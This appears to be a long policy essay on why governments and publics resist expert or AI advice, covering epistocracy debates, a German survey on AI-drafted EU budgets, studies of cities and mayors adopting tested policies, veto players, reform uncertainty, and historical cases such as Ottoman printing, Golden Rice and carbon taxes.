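Rost considers the objection that a ruler whom nobody can understand was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that the standards aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who cares only about outcomes could accept those findings and still reject the demand that a ruler be understandable. Rost's case also involves a single system with formal authority, and he accepts that several systems checking one another might do better.

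Fear of blame can make an AI's advice effectively binding, even on an official who understands it well. Suppose a minister thinks the AI's plan has a 30% chance of failing and her own has a 10% chance. If she follows the AI and its plan fails, she suffers 1 unit of blame. If she overrules it and her plan fails, she suffers 5. Her expected blame is 0.3 for following the AI and 0.5 for overruling it, so following it is safer for her career, even though she thinks its plan is three times as likely to fail.

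Under Shulman's remedy for political caution, the more voters punish a leader for ignoring the adviser, the less the leader is really deciding. A ruling like the Albanian court's, which keeps legal responsibility with the official, wouldn't prevent this. The AI would have power over the leader's decisions but not authority in Estlund's sense.

### The case for giving way

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable), agrees that expertise gives nobody a right to command. A nutritionist may not force people onto a diet, even a good one. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan instead bases his case on an "anti-authority tenet", roughly the principle that incompetence can be a reason to deny people power over others. Someone who refuses a good diet mostly harms himself, but a minister who ignores a sound warning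 about an epidemic harms people who had no say in the decision.

This is a better argument than the one Estlund attacks, and it makes refusing good advice seem much harder to excuse. But someone would have to set the test for incompetence, and reasonable people could dispute that test as easily as they dispute the experts.

Many philosophers defend democracy because it protects rights and brings peace and prosperity. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman argues that if an AI could do all this better, and its makers had solved the problems of bias, hacking and manipulation, anyone who defends democracy on these grounds would, to be consistent, have a moral obligation to let it govern. Arguments from equality may not help, because they object to some people standing above others, and an AI wouldn't be a member of society with a rank in it. The remaining worry is that people would feel alienated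 from laws they had no part in making, but Lechterman suspects that many would accept that loss in exchange for much less injustice.

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* gives a more practical reason for refusing. Obeying an expert makes sense only if it is easier to identify the right expert and follow the instructions than to weigh the reasons oneself. In a divided society, citizens may have no reason to obey any expert, or reason to obey different ones. A single AI with a public record might overcome this difficulty. But if each faction helped build systems it trusted, as Shulman proposes, and those systems disagreed, the difficulty could return.

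Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, thinks Estlund's argument does not refute every form of expert rule, but adds that the options available may depend on who chooses. People might obey a strict quarantine if their parliament had voted for it but evade the same quarantine if an AI had imposed it. The parliament could then get better results with its second-best option than the AI would with the best one.

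Resistance can also be a safeguard, but it becomes harder to justify as systems improve. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recommendations are good and 5 are harmful, and that suspicious officials stop 80% of the harmful ones but also 10% of the good ones. They prevent 4 mistakes and lose 9.5 good policies, which is worthwhile if the average harmful policy does at least 2.4 times as much harm as the average good one does good. If 99 of 100 recommendations are good, the same suspicion prevents 0.8 mistakes and loses 9.9 good policies, so the harm would have to be more than 12 times the benefit. The risk of a rare disaster might still justify that much suspicion, but routine decisions probably wouldn't. Officials also need to know which of the two systems they have, and they can't find out if they have stopped checking its recommendations.

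### How citizens judge

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested whether people object to AI decisions in the way the philosophers suggest. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three descriptions of how the European Union sets its annual budget. The first described the real procedure, in which politicians propose, debate and adopt the budget. In the second, an AI calculates the best distribution within hours and officials then sign it. In the third, an AI drafts the budget, but the EU's political institutions debate it and can change it. All participants saw the same chart of where the money goes, then rated the procedure from 1 to 5.

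| Average rating | Politicians alone | AI drafts, politicians decide | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

Starke and Lünich expected people to rate the AI's results above the politicians', but people rated them lower. When an AI wrote the draft and politicians had the final say, ratings were almost the same as for the existing procedure. The only clear difference was that people saw less chance for citizens to take part, and they already rated that chance very low under the existing procedure.

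The acceptance scores fit Estlund's view fairly well. Acceptance fell by 0.48 points when the AI decided alone, and giving the decision back to politicians recovered 0.45 of those points. Expectations about results can't easily explain the recovery, because people's expectations didn't differ significantly between the two AI procedures. But nobody told participants that the AI had a better record than the politicians, so the experiment can't show whether they would have refused an adviser they knew to be right. The panel also wasn't representative of Germans, and nearly 60% of participants had a university-level education.

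General surveys suggest that many people have no firm objection to rule by AI. In a 2019 survey cited by Starke and Lünich, 25% of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, cited by Lechterman, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. The two surveys' questions differ too much for the results to show a trend, and the second may have measured dislike of politicians as much as enthusiasm for AI.

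### What resistance may signal

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people who look only at performance will mistake resistance for ignorance and respond with better explanations or better models. Abiri reads resistance as a sign that nobody with recognised authority approved the system, that its reasons are opaque, or that people have no way to challenge it. In his main example, social media platforms gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

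If Abiri is right, a more capable system would remove only some of the resistance, because it could explain its advice better but couldn't give itself authority. His remedies are mostly legal: rules adopted by a body that the public already recognises, reasons in familiar language, and an impartial review that can change the result. For policy advice, Parliament could require ministers to publish the AI's recommendation alongside their own reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and it could pass that law regardless of how capable the system was.

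Governments could also reduce the resistance without earning the public's acceptance. Abiri cites an experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal formalities made even online censorship seem more legitimate, without any guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. So public acceptance of an AI adviser wouldn't prove that Estlund's question had an answer.

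Abiri's reading can't cover every case, since some people oppose a recommendation because it would cost them money. Researchers could test how far it applies by repeating the EU budget experiment and showing half of each group solid evidence that the AI's past budgets had worked better than the politicians'. If that evidence made people accept the AI deciding alone as readily as the procedure where politicians decide, most of what looked like an objection of principle would have been distrust, which better performance can reduce. If the gap in acceptance remained, even a flawless record would not close it.

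## Institutional inertia, veto players and organised losers

A government can trust a recommendation, want its results and accept the adviser's right to give it, but still not act on it. Perhaps no one is responsible for carrying it out, someone with a veto prefers the current policy, or the people who would lose fight harder than those who would gain. Better advice can help with all of these obstacles, but a more accurate forecast sometimes makes a good reform less likely to pass.

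### Proven improvements that cities dropped

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. The trials tested letters, postcards, emails and texts that asked residents to do things like pay an overdue fine or have a free medical check-up. Each city sent different versions to randomly chosen people and compared the results. On average, the redesigned messages raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

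Few recommendations are easier to adopt than these, because the changes were cheap, the cities' own staff had helped design them, and most legal and political objections had come up before the trials began. Yet when the researchers contacted the departments years later, the cities had adopted only 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%.

Evidence that a message worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement (one too large to attribute easily to chance) and 25% of the rest. Whether the city had already been sending something similar predicted adoption much better. Cities adopted the change in 14 of the 21 cases where a trial reworded an existing message, but in only 6 of the 52 where it introduced a new one.

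The paper's percentages imply that cities kept only one of the 23 new messages that had brought a significant improvement. Two of those they dropped had raised the response by more than 20 points. The evidence mattered far more for existing messages, where cities adopted nine of the ten that had brought a significant improvement and five of the other eleven.

DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia for cities adopting results less often when a trial tested a new message than when it changed an existing one. Somebody already prints and posts an existing letter every year, so adopting the result only means changing the words. When the trial of a new letter ends, nobody sends it again unless someone sets up a routine for it. Postage costs can't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either,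 because it also appeared between trials within the same city. But nobody chose at random which messages would be new, so some hidden difference could still explain part of the gap.

An AI adviser could use this finding by fitting its recommendations to what a government already does. A new letter that would raise payments by 3 points, with a 12% chance of adoption, has an expected benefit of 0.36 points. Rewording an existing letter might raise them by only 1 point, but with a 67% chance of adoption the expected benefit is 0.67 points. The adviser would have to know about the inertia, though, and human experts underestimated it. The 118 people who forecast the study's results, mostly researchers and staff of similar teams, expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55.

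The trials also had some influence beyond the messages themselves. In 22% of cases, cities said they had used similar ideas for another purpose or gone on to run their own trials. These are self-reports, but they suggest that counting adopted recommendations misses some of what officials learn from good advice.

### Mayors who listened

Brazilian mayors responded to research more readily. In one of two experiments in *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 local officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up lottery tickets, which might win them a trip to the United States, to learn what a real study had found. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further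 when the study was larger, but about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Such letters are cheap, and studies had found that they work. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from 32% in the uninvited group.

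This is a large effect for 45 minutes, but more than half of the mayors who heard good evidence for a cheap, simple policy were still not using it a year or two later.

Hjort and colleagues accept that something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned that tax reminder letters exist, or remembered that unpaid taxes were a problem, and a bare recommendation from the organisers might have worked just as well. If so, an AI adviser that mayors already trusted could change policy without offering much evidence, even if its advice was bad.

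The two studies differ in who received the advice. A Brazilian mayor has wide powers and can order the tax office to send a letter, while many of the American contacts were departmental staff. But having a department's director or chief on an American trial made no clear difference to adoption, so seniority probably isn't the whole explanation.

Routine may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that, among attending mayors who already sent a letter, the session persuaded 42% to adopt the recommended wording. For the other changes the session encouraged, such as starting to send letters, the estimate was 3%. The 42% estimate is imprecise, and a different model also fits the data.

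### Whether AI could do the implementing work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work. They expect the last of these to set the speed of AI's effects and to take decades. They compare this to electrification. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the floors and reorganised the work, which also took decades.

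People who expect faster change reply that a highly capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might do the reorganising itself by redesigning the factory, writing the new procedures and training the staff. In an American city, it could set up the mailing list for a new letter, schedule the letter for every March and report on the results.

DellaVigna and colleagues' survey of city officials gives each side some support. It asked how much seven kinds of help would matter, and covered 25 trials whose successful messages the city hadn't adopted, as well as 45 officials from elsewhere. AI could supply several kinds, including technical support, training and staff time. But the officials rated priority from their leaders highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One explained that if managers don't expect staff to do this work, "it falls off their priority list".

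AI might reduce this obstacle indirectly by cutting the effort a task takes, because easier tasks need less priority. A manager who wouldn't spend two weeks of staff time on a new letter might agree to it if it took only two minutes. But the manager would then run short of attention. If an AI prepared 1,000 changes a year and each deserved half an hour of thought, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or more than 12 full working weeks.

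DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that only systems that automatically adopt the most successful version, as some companies' systems do, would remove the inertia. A city council could decide once to let software send whichever tax reminder brought in the most money. This would suit the wording of letters, but few legislatures would let software change the pension age whenever its forecasts improved.

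A city could cheaply test the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by having an AI prepare everything needed to continue a random half of its successful new messages and leaving the rest to the staff. If adoption of the prepared messages rose from around 12% towards 67%, missing labour was most of the problem, but if it hardly rose, the obstacle was one that extra labour doesn't fix.

### Vetoes

A veto player, meaning a person or institution whose consent is needed to change policy, can block a change that is otherwise ready to be adopted. The number of veto players varies from country to country. In Greece, for example, a new law needs the consent of parliament. In the United States, it needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*,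 argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, differ more in what they want, and each become more united internally.

Suppose the state pays for 50% of elderly care. One veto player wants 30%, another wants 70%, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to its own ideal. The second would veto a cut to 40%, and the first would veto a rise to 60%. No change in either direction can pass, however good the advice behind it.

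The same two players could agree to a large reform if the present policy were 0.9, because both would want to pay for less and would prefer any policy between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding a third veto player who wants 0.6 would make no difference, because anyone whose preferred policy lies between theirs also prefers those policies to 0.9. Tsebelis says the outer players "absorb" the middle one. Counting the vetoes in a constitution can therefore exaggerate how hard a reform will be, and an AI adviser would do better to find out what each veto player wants.

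Advice can break the deadlock at 0.5 if it changes what one of the players wants. For example, the player at 0.7 may have badly underestimated the cost of care and would move to 0.4 after seeing accurate figures. Both players would then prefer 0.4 to the present policy. Information can also create a deadlock. If the players had started at 0.3 and 0.4, both would have supported a cut, but it would fail if a new forecast of the benefits moved the second player to 0.6.

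An adviser can also bring in a second issue, as in the trade between shop opening and school funding, or look for a way around the veto. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes how French President François Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances. The government's majority then passed the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A highly capable AI system should be very good at finding such routes, but it could also help opponents find and close them.

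Countries sometimes remove a veto altogether. In practice, European governments had decided unanimously in the Council of Ministers, so any one of them could block a measure. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced decisions by a large majority. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and according to Tsebelis, Europe completed its single market within five years.

Every government had to agree to give up its own veto. Governments may have agreed because they expected to gain from many future votes and did not know which ones they would lose. If each government had learned from an AI exactly which votes it would lose, agreement might have been harder.

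Removing vetoes isn't always an improvement. Tsebelis points out that people's desire for stable policy depends on whether they like the present policy, and a veto that blocks good advice may later block a terrible idea. He also argues that when legislators can't agree, judges and officials may make the rules themselves. AI advice that fails in a deadlocked legislature could therefore still become policy through an agency, with less public debate.

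### When nobody knows who will gain

A forecast of who will lose can also decide an ordinary majority vote. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) try to explain why governments reject reforms that would make their countries richer. Their explanation requires only that some voters don't know whether they will gain. It works even if voters are rational, don't mind risk and know exactly how many people will gain.

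The table applies the argument to 100 voters and two reforms. For each reform, 40 voters know how it will affect them and 60 know only the odds.

| | Reform A | Reform B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 who know their result | All gain 5 | All lose 3 |
| The 60 who don't | 20 gain 5, 40 lose 3 | 15 gain 20, 45 lose 3 |
| Total gain | 180 | 45 |
| What each of the 60 expects | A loss of 0.33 | A gain of 2.75 |
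| Vote without a forecast | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes, 60 to 40 |
| Vote when everyone knows | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails, 15 to 85 |

Under reform A, the 60 uncertain voters would together gain 100 points and lose 120, so each expects to lose a third of a point and votes no. The reform fails although most people would gain from it. It would pass if an AI could identify the 20 hidden winners. Identifying 11 of them would be enough, since they and the 40 certain winners would make a majority of 51.

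Reform B also makes the country richer, but its benefits go to only 15 people. It passes because 60 people each hope to be among those 15. Once a forecast names the losers, the reform fails, and here too, naming 11 of the 60 as losers would be enough to defeat it.

A minister who wanted reform B would have a reason to keep the forecast secret. Secrecy might work if the government alone had a capable AI. But if voters could each ask their own AI how a bill would affect them, they would find out anyway. Good forecasts would then help reforms that benefit a majority and hurt reforms that give large benefits to a few, even when both raise total income.

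Without a forecast, wrongly rejecting a reform is a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly passing one. After reform B passes, 85 people discover that they are losing and can repeal it. When voters reject reform A, they never learn who would have gained, so they will reject it again next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. AI could reduce this bias by letting people learn how a reform would affect them without having to try it.

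The main example is opening a country to trade, which authoritarian governments in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey did against the wishes of business. Business later became the policy's staunchest defender. This fits the model, because it was hard to predict which industries and owners would do well. It doesn't prove the model, since businesses may have changed their minds for other reasons.

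A 2004 comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argues that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and that they then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. An early forecast could therefore lead voters to reject a reform that most of them would have supported within a few years. A better forecast would include those moves, but people who have not yet changed jobs may not believe that they will.

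The forecast would also be difficult. In Fernandez and Rodrik's formal version, workers don't know how costly it will be to change industries until they have paid for the training. To name the winners, an AI would have to predict how well particular people would do at jobs they have never tried. It might manage this for many of them by using their work histories, but the government would need very detailed data on its citizens.

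### Small groups with a lot to lose

Lobbying can also stop a reform. Fernandez and Rodrik describe an older explanation, that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake. Consider a subsidy that pays 500 firms £80,000 a year each and costs 10 million taxpayers £5 a year each. Abolishing it would save taxpayers £50 million a year and cost the firms £40 million. Every firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly any taxpayer would spend an evening opposing the subsidy to save £5.

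Hall's automated delegates might change this. If software could read the bill, work out the taxpayer's share and write to a legislator for a penny, even £5 would be worth defending. The firms could use AI too, but they were already lobbying, so cheaper lobbying would probably help the taxpayers more. Much depends on whether legislators take notice of letters sent so cheaply and in such large numbers.

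### Why losers don't believe promises

In principle, the winners from either reform could fully compensate the losers and still gain. Under reform A, the 60 winners could pay 2 each, which would raise 120 and cover the losses of the other 40. Each winner would still gain 3.

The losers have good reason to distrust an offer of compensation, because after the reform the winners have a majority and can vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that compensation schemes can give the majority an incentive to break the agreement, and losers who foresee this will oppose the reform from the start.

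Reform B is different because its losers would be the majority. The 15 winners could cover all the losses by paying 17 each, and each would still keep 3. They would have a reason to keep paying, because the other 85 could repeal the reform if they stopped. A promise of compensation is more believable when the losers keep the power to undo the change. It is less believable if the losers' factories have already closed and repeal wouldn't reopen them.

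A highly capable AI system could identify who should be compensated for losses from a reform and calculate the payments, which would make compensation cheaper and more accurate. But it couldn't stop the next parliament from cancelling the payments. Its best advice might be to pay people before the reform begins, though the government would then have to find the money before the reform produced any gains.

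### Rulers who fear losing power

Broken promises matter most to people who would lose power as well as money. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that these people successfully block economic progress. Groups that lose money but have no power usually can't stop it, and the Luddites, English weavers who resisted mechanisation, failed to. Groups that are sure of keeping power have little reason to stop it, because they can tax the gains.

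In a simplified version of their model, a ruler who collects 10 while in power and has a 90% chance of staying there expects 9. If railways would raise the amount collected to 15 but cut the chance of staying in power to 50% by bringing people and ideas together, the ruler would expect only 7.5 and would block them. If railways left the chance at 90%, the ruler would expect 13.5 and welcome them. The country could offer to compensate a ruler who stepped aside, but a ruler without power couldn't make anyone pay.

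Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Russia had only about 500 kilometres of railway in 1850, when Britain had nearly 10,000. They say their explanation of why the two countries' elites behaved differently is speculative.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, add that rulers are most likely to block progress when they face little competition but could still fall. Secure rulers have little to fear from change, and those who face strong competition have to deliver growth or lose office. Foreign threats can make blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade.

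Shulman's adviser persuades leaders by showing them what will keep them in office, so in such a country it would sometimes recommend against the railways. A better forecast would help where the ruler's fears were exaggerated. If the railways would in fact cut the chance of staying in power only from 90% to 80%, the ruler would expect 12 and should build them. But if the danger was real, a more accurate adviser would only make the ruler more certain about blocking them.

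Adopting AI could itself put some officials in the ruler's position. The head of a finance ministry may owe much of her influence to being the person who can explain the figures. If an AI explained them to every minister, she would lose that influence, and no pay rise would make up for it. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, she would resist the system more if another office controlled it than if her own did.

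AI could also remove a ruler's reason for blocking progress by making him harder to overthrow. In one version of the 2006 model, a ruler knows which regions are dangerous and concentrates his forces there. If two of ten regions are dangerous, a ruler with 1,000 soldiers can post 500 to each of those two. After industrialisation, trouble could start in any region, so he has to post 100 soldiers to each of the ten, and a revolt is more likely to succeed. An AI that predicted the new centres of unrest would let him concentrate his forces again. He could then safely allow the railways, and his subjects would become richer but find it harder to remove him.

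## How long resistance has lasted in the past

A ruler who blocks the railways will eventually die or lose power, and his successor may build them. Resistance that looks permanent can therefore be temporary, and the harm it does depends partly on how long it lasts.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a recommendation has a 5% chance of being adopted each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that it is still unused is 0.95^20, or 36%, after 20 years and 8% after 50. If a better adviser doubled the yearly chance to 10%, the 20-year figure would fall to 12%.

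In this model, governments eventually adopt every recommendation, so resistance can delay adoption but not block it. A blocked recommendation would have a zero chance of adoption each year, but a delayed one can look the same for a long time. A recommendation with a 0.5% chance of adoption each year has a 90% chance of still being unused after 20 years.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing in Arabic script is the standard example of a technology that was resisted for centuries. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by the 1450s, but the first Turkish-Muslim press opened in Istanbul only after Sultan Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika permission in 1727. In the traditional account, two earlier sultans had banned printing.

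The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is weak. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to a rumour in early modern Europe that Ottomans adopted in the nineteenth century and historians made the standard account in the twentieth. She argues that the available sources do not support the claim, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023).

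Ottomans may still have had religious objections. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an early European report that Ottomans thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. This is an outsider's account, and an objection to printing scripture wouldn't explain why nobody printed books on medicine or geography.

The sultan's permission also changed little at first. His decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. But Müteferrika's press produced fewer than 20 titles by 1742, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century. In Cairo, the government started printing in the 1820s and commercial presses followed in the 1850s, according to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*.

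If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread faster once it was permitted. Perhaps few people wanted printed books, since most couldn't read and scribes already supplied those who could. The gap of about 270 years between Gutenberg and Müteferrika is a poor estimate of how long religious or official resistance can last, because a lack of demand may explain some of it, possibly most.

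### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed in 2005, so opponents weren't responsible for all of the early delay.

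In the Philippines, the developers applied for field trials on 28 February 2017, and opponents sent a joint protest letter less than six weeks later, according to the decision of the country's Court of Appeals. The opponents included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups. They raised concerns about safety and about who would control farmers' seeds.

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. Pulta (2024) reports in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already given the rice positive safety evaluations.

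Even a highly capable AI system couldn't establish a crop's environmental effects with full certainty. However, the court allowed growing to resume once the government agencies proved that the rice was safe and met all legal requirements. AI might help them prove this if judges accepted less than certainty.

PhilRice, the state rice institute that helped develop the crop, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the review was still going on in December 2025 and that the government had halted even its own projects to support the rice. That was nearly nine years after the protest letter.

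In April 2026 regulators approved a different engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc. By June MASIPAG was demanding that they suspend it, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event for members of the judiciary that autumn, which included a visit to a seed plant. ISAAA, a pro-biotechnology organisation, held the event with the industry group CropLife.

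### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had to end an existing industry. According to ERR's *Merz*, the country's 37 reactors had supplied up to 30% of its electricity since 1961. The Green party, founded in West Germany in 1980, campaigned against them. It later entered government with the Social Democrats, and in 2000 it reached an agreement to phase the reactors out gradually.

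Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, Merkel brought the closures forward again. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power "irreversible", although he agreed with the president of the European Commission that reducing nuclear power had been a strategic mistake, according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es* (2026). Persuading him further would not change the policy, because he lacks the votes. According to ERR, changing course would take a parliamentary majority, but the Social Democrats in his coalition are opposed, and he refuses to work with the far-right AfD,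 whose votes he would need instead.

Others dispute that the exit is technically irreversible. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government a restart was feasible and sensible. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reports that the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a stronger role for nuclear power in November. But nuclear specialists are hardly neutral, and the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, responds that wind and solar power are cheaper and produce no radioactive waste. Germany therefore isn't a clear case of a government refusing good advice.

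This case does show how delaying advice can end up blocking it. Workers are dismantling the closed plants, so a restart becomes harder each year even if nobody's opinion changes. A future government might accept the advice only after the plants can no longer be restarted.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that children can pass the changes on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

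Many of the experts on heritable genome editing are among those resisting it. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of the inventors of the editing tool CRISPR, called for a pause of around five years, according to *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019). They said they did not want a permanent ban. The pause would have ended in about 2024.

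In May 2025, three organisations from the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium on embryo editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, in response to companies that were trying to normalise it. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued against any use for at least the next ten years in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026). A pause can last as long as a ban if its supporters keep renewing it, and the earliest end date for this one has already moved from about 2024 to 2035 and then to 2036.

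Smith and Hunt give three reasons: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Research may settle the question of safety. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (June 2026), Knoepfler praised new work on human embryos at Columbia University but still wanted a temporary moratorium. Safer methods would not address the fear of a new eugenics, which helped to produce laws in many countries. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 29 of these countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty.

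A highly capable system might well give the same advice as Smith and Hunt. If so, the years of restraint since 2018 would count as people following that advice.

### Central banks and carbon prices

Governments have responded very differently to two pieces of advice from economists. One was to let central banks set interest rates without taking orders from ministers. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why governments struggle to keep promises of low inflation. Once people expect prices to be stable, a government can create a short boom by letting inflation rise, perhaps just before an election. People who foresee this don't believe the promise, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. People are more likely to believe a promise of low inflation from a central bank that ministers can't instruct.

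West Germany already had an independent central bank. New Zealand passed a law in 1989 making its central bank independent, the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made independence a condition of joining the euro, and Britain and Japan followed in 1997. Central bank independence went from an academic argument to normal practice across much of the world in about two decades.

Several circumstances made the change easier to adopt. The high inflation of the 1970s had made voters and politicians want what the economists were offering. Parliament could usually make the change with one law, nobody had to pay a new charge, and ministers could blame someone else for high interest rates. Competition for investors added to the pressure to adopt it.

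Governments can also take away a central bank's independence in practice without changing the law. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. In the United States, President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board in August 2025, and the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026.

The economists also recommended making polluters pay for their carbon emissions, through a tax or tradable permits. Arthur Pigou set out the general argument for taxing such harms in 1920, and economists were applying it to carbon by the 1970s. In 2019 more than 3,000 American economists signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax, but Congress has never passed one.

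Elsewhere the record is mixed. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990. Australia began charging for carbon in 2012 and repealed the charge two years later. Canada ended its charge on consumers' fuel in 2025, after six years, but kept carbon pricing for large industrial emitters. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that carbon prices covered about 28% of global emissions. In 2026 the European Union began applying its carbon charge to some imports. Resistance to this advice lasted less than 20 years in Finland and has lasted about 50 in the United States.

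The repeals show that governments can reverse adoption, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose that each year a government without a carbon price has a 5% chance of introducing one, and a government with one has a 5% chance of repealing it. Every government would eventually introduce a carbon price, but in the long run only half would have one at any given time. An adviser that doubled the chance of adoption without changing the chance of repeal would raise that share to two-thirds.

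Central bank independence spread much faster than carbon taxes. The difference in how visible their costs are explains this better than distrust of economists does, since economists recommended both policies. Drivers notice a carbon tax whenever they fill up, while few voters could say what central bank independence costs them.

### Technologies that societies declined to use

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because it would harm others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) and challenge trials, which Shulman mentioned as a way to speed up vaccines.

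AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Researchers did not run a challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials and been approved.

These cases suggest that resistance can strengthen itself by preventing work that might answer the objections. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high cost then became another reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but blocking small experiments removes one way to find out whether it is.

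Resistance can also weaken suddenly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports that geoengineering was first proposed in 1974 and that a scientific taboo on discussing it lasted until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Even so, no country has used geoengineering to cool the planet.

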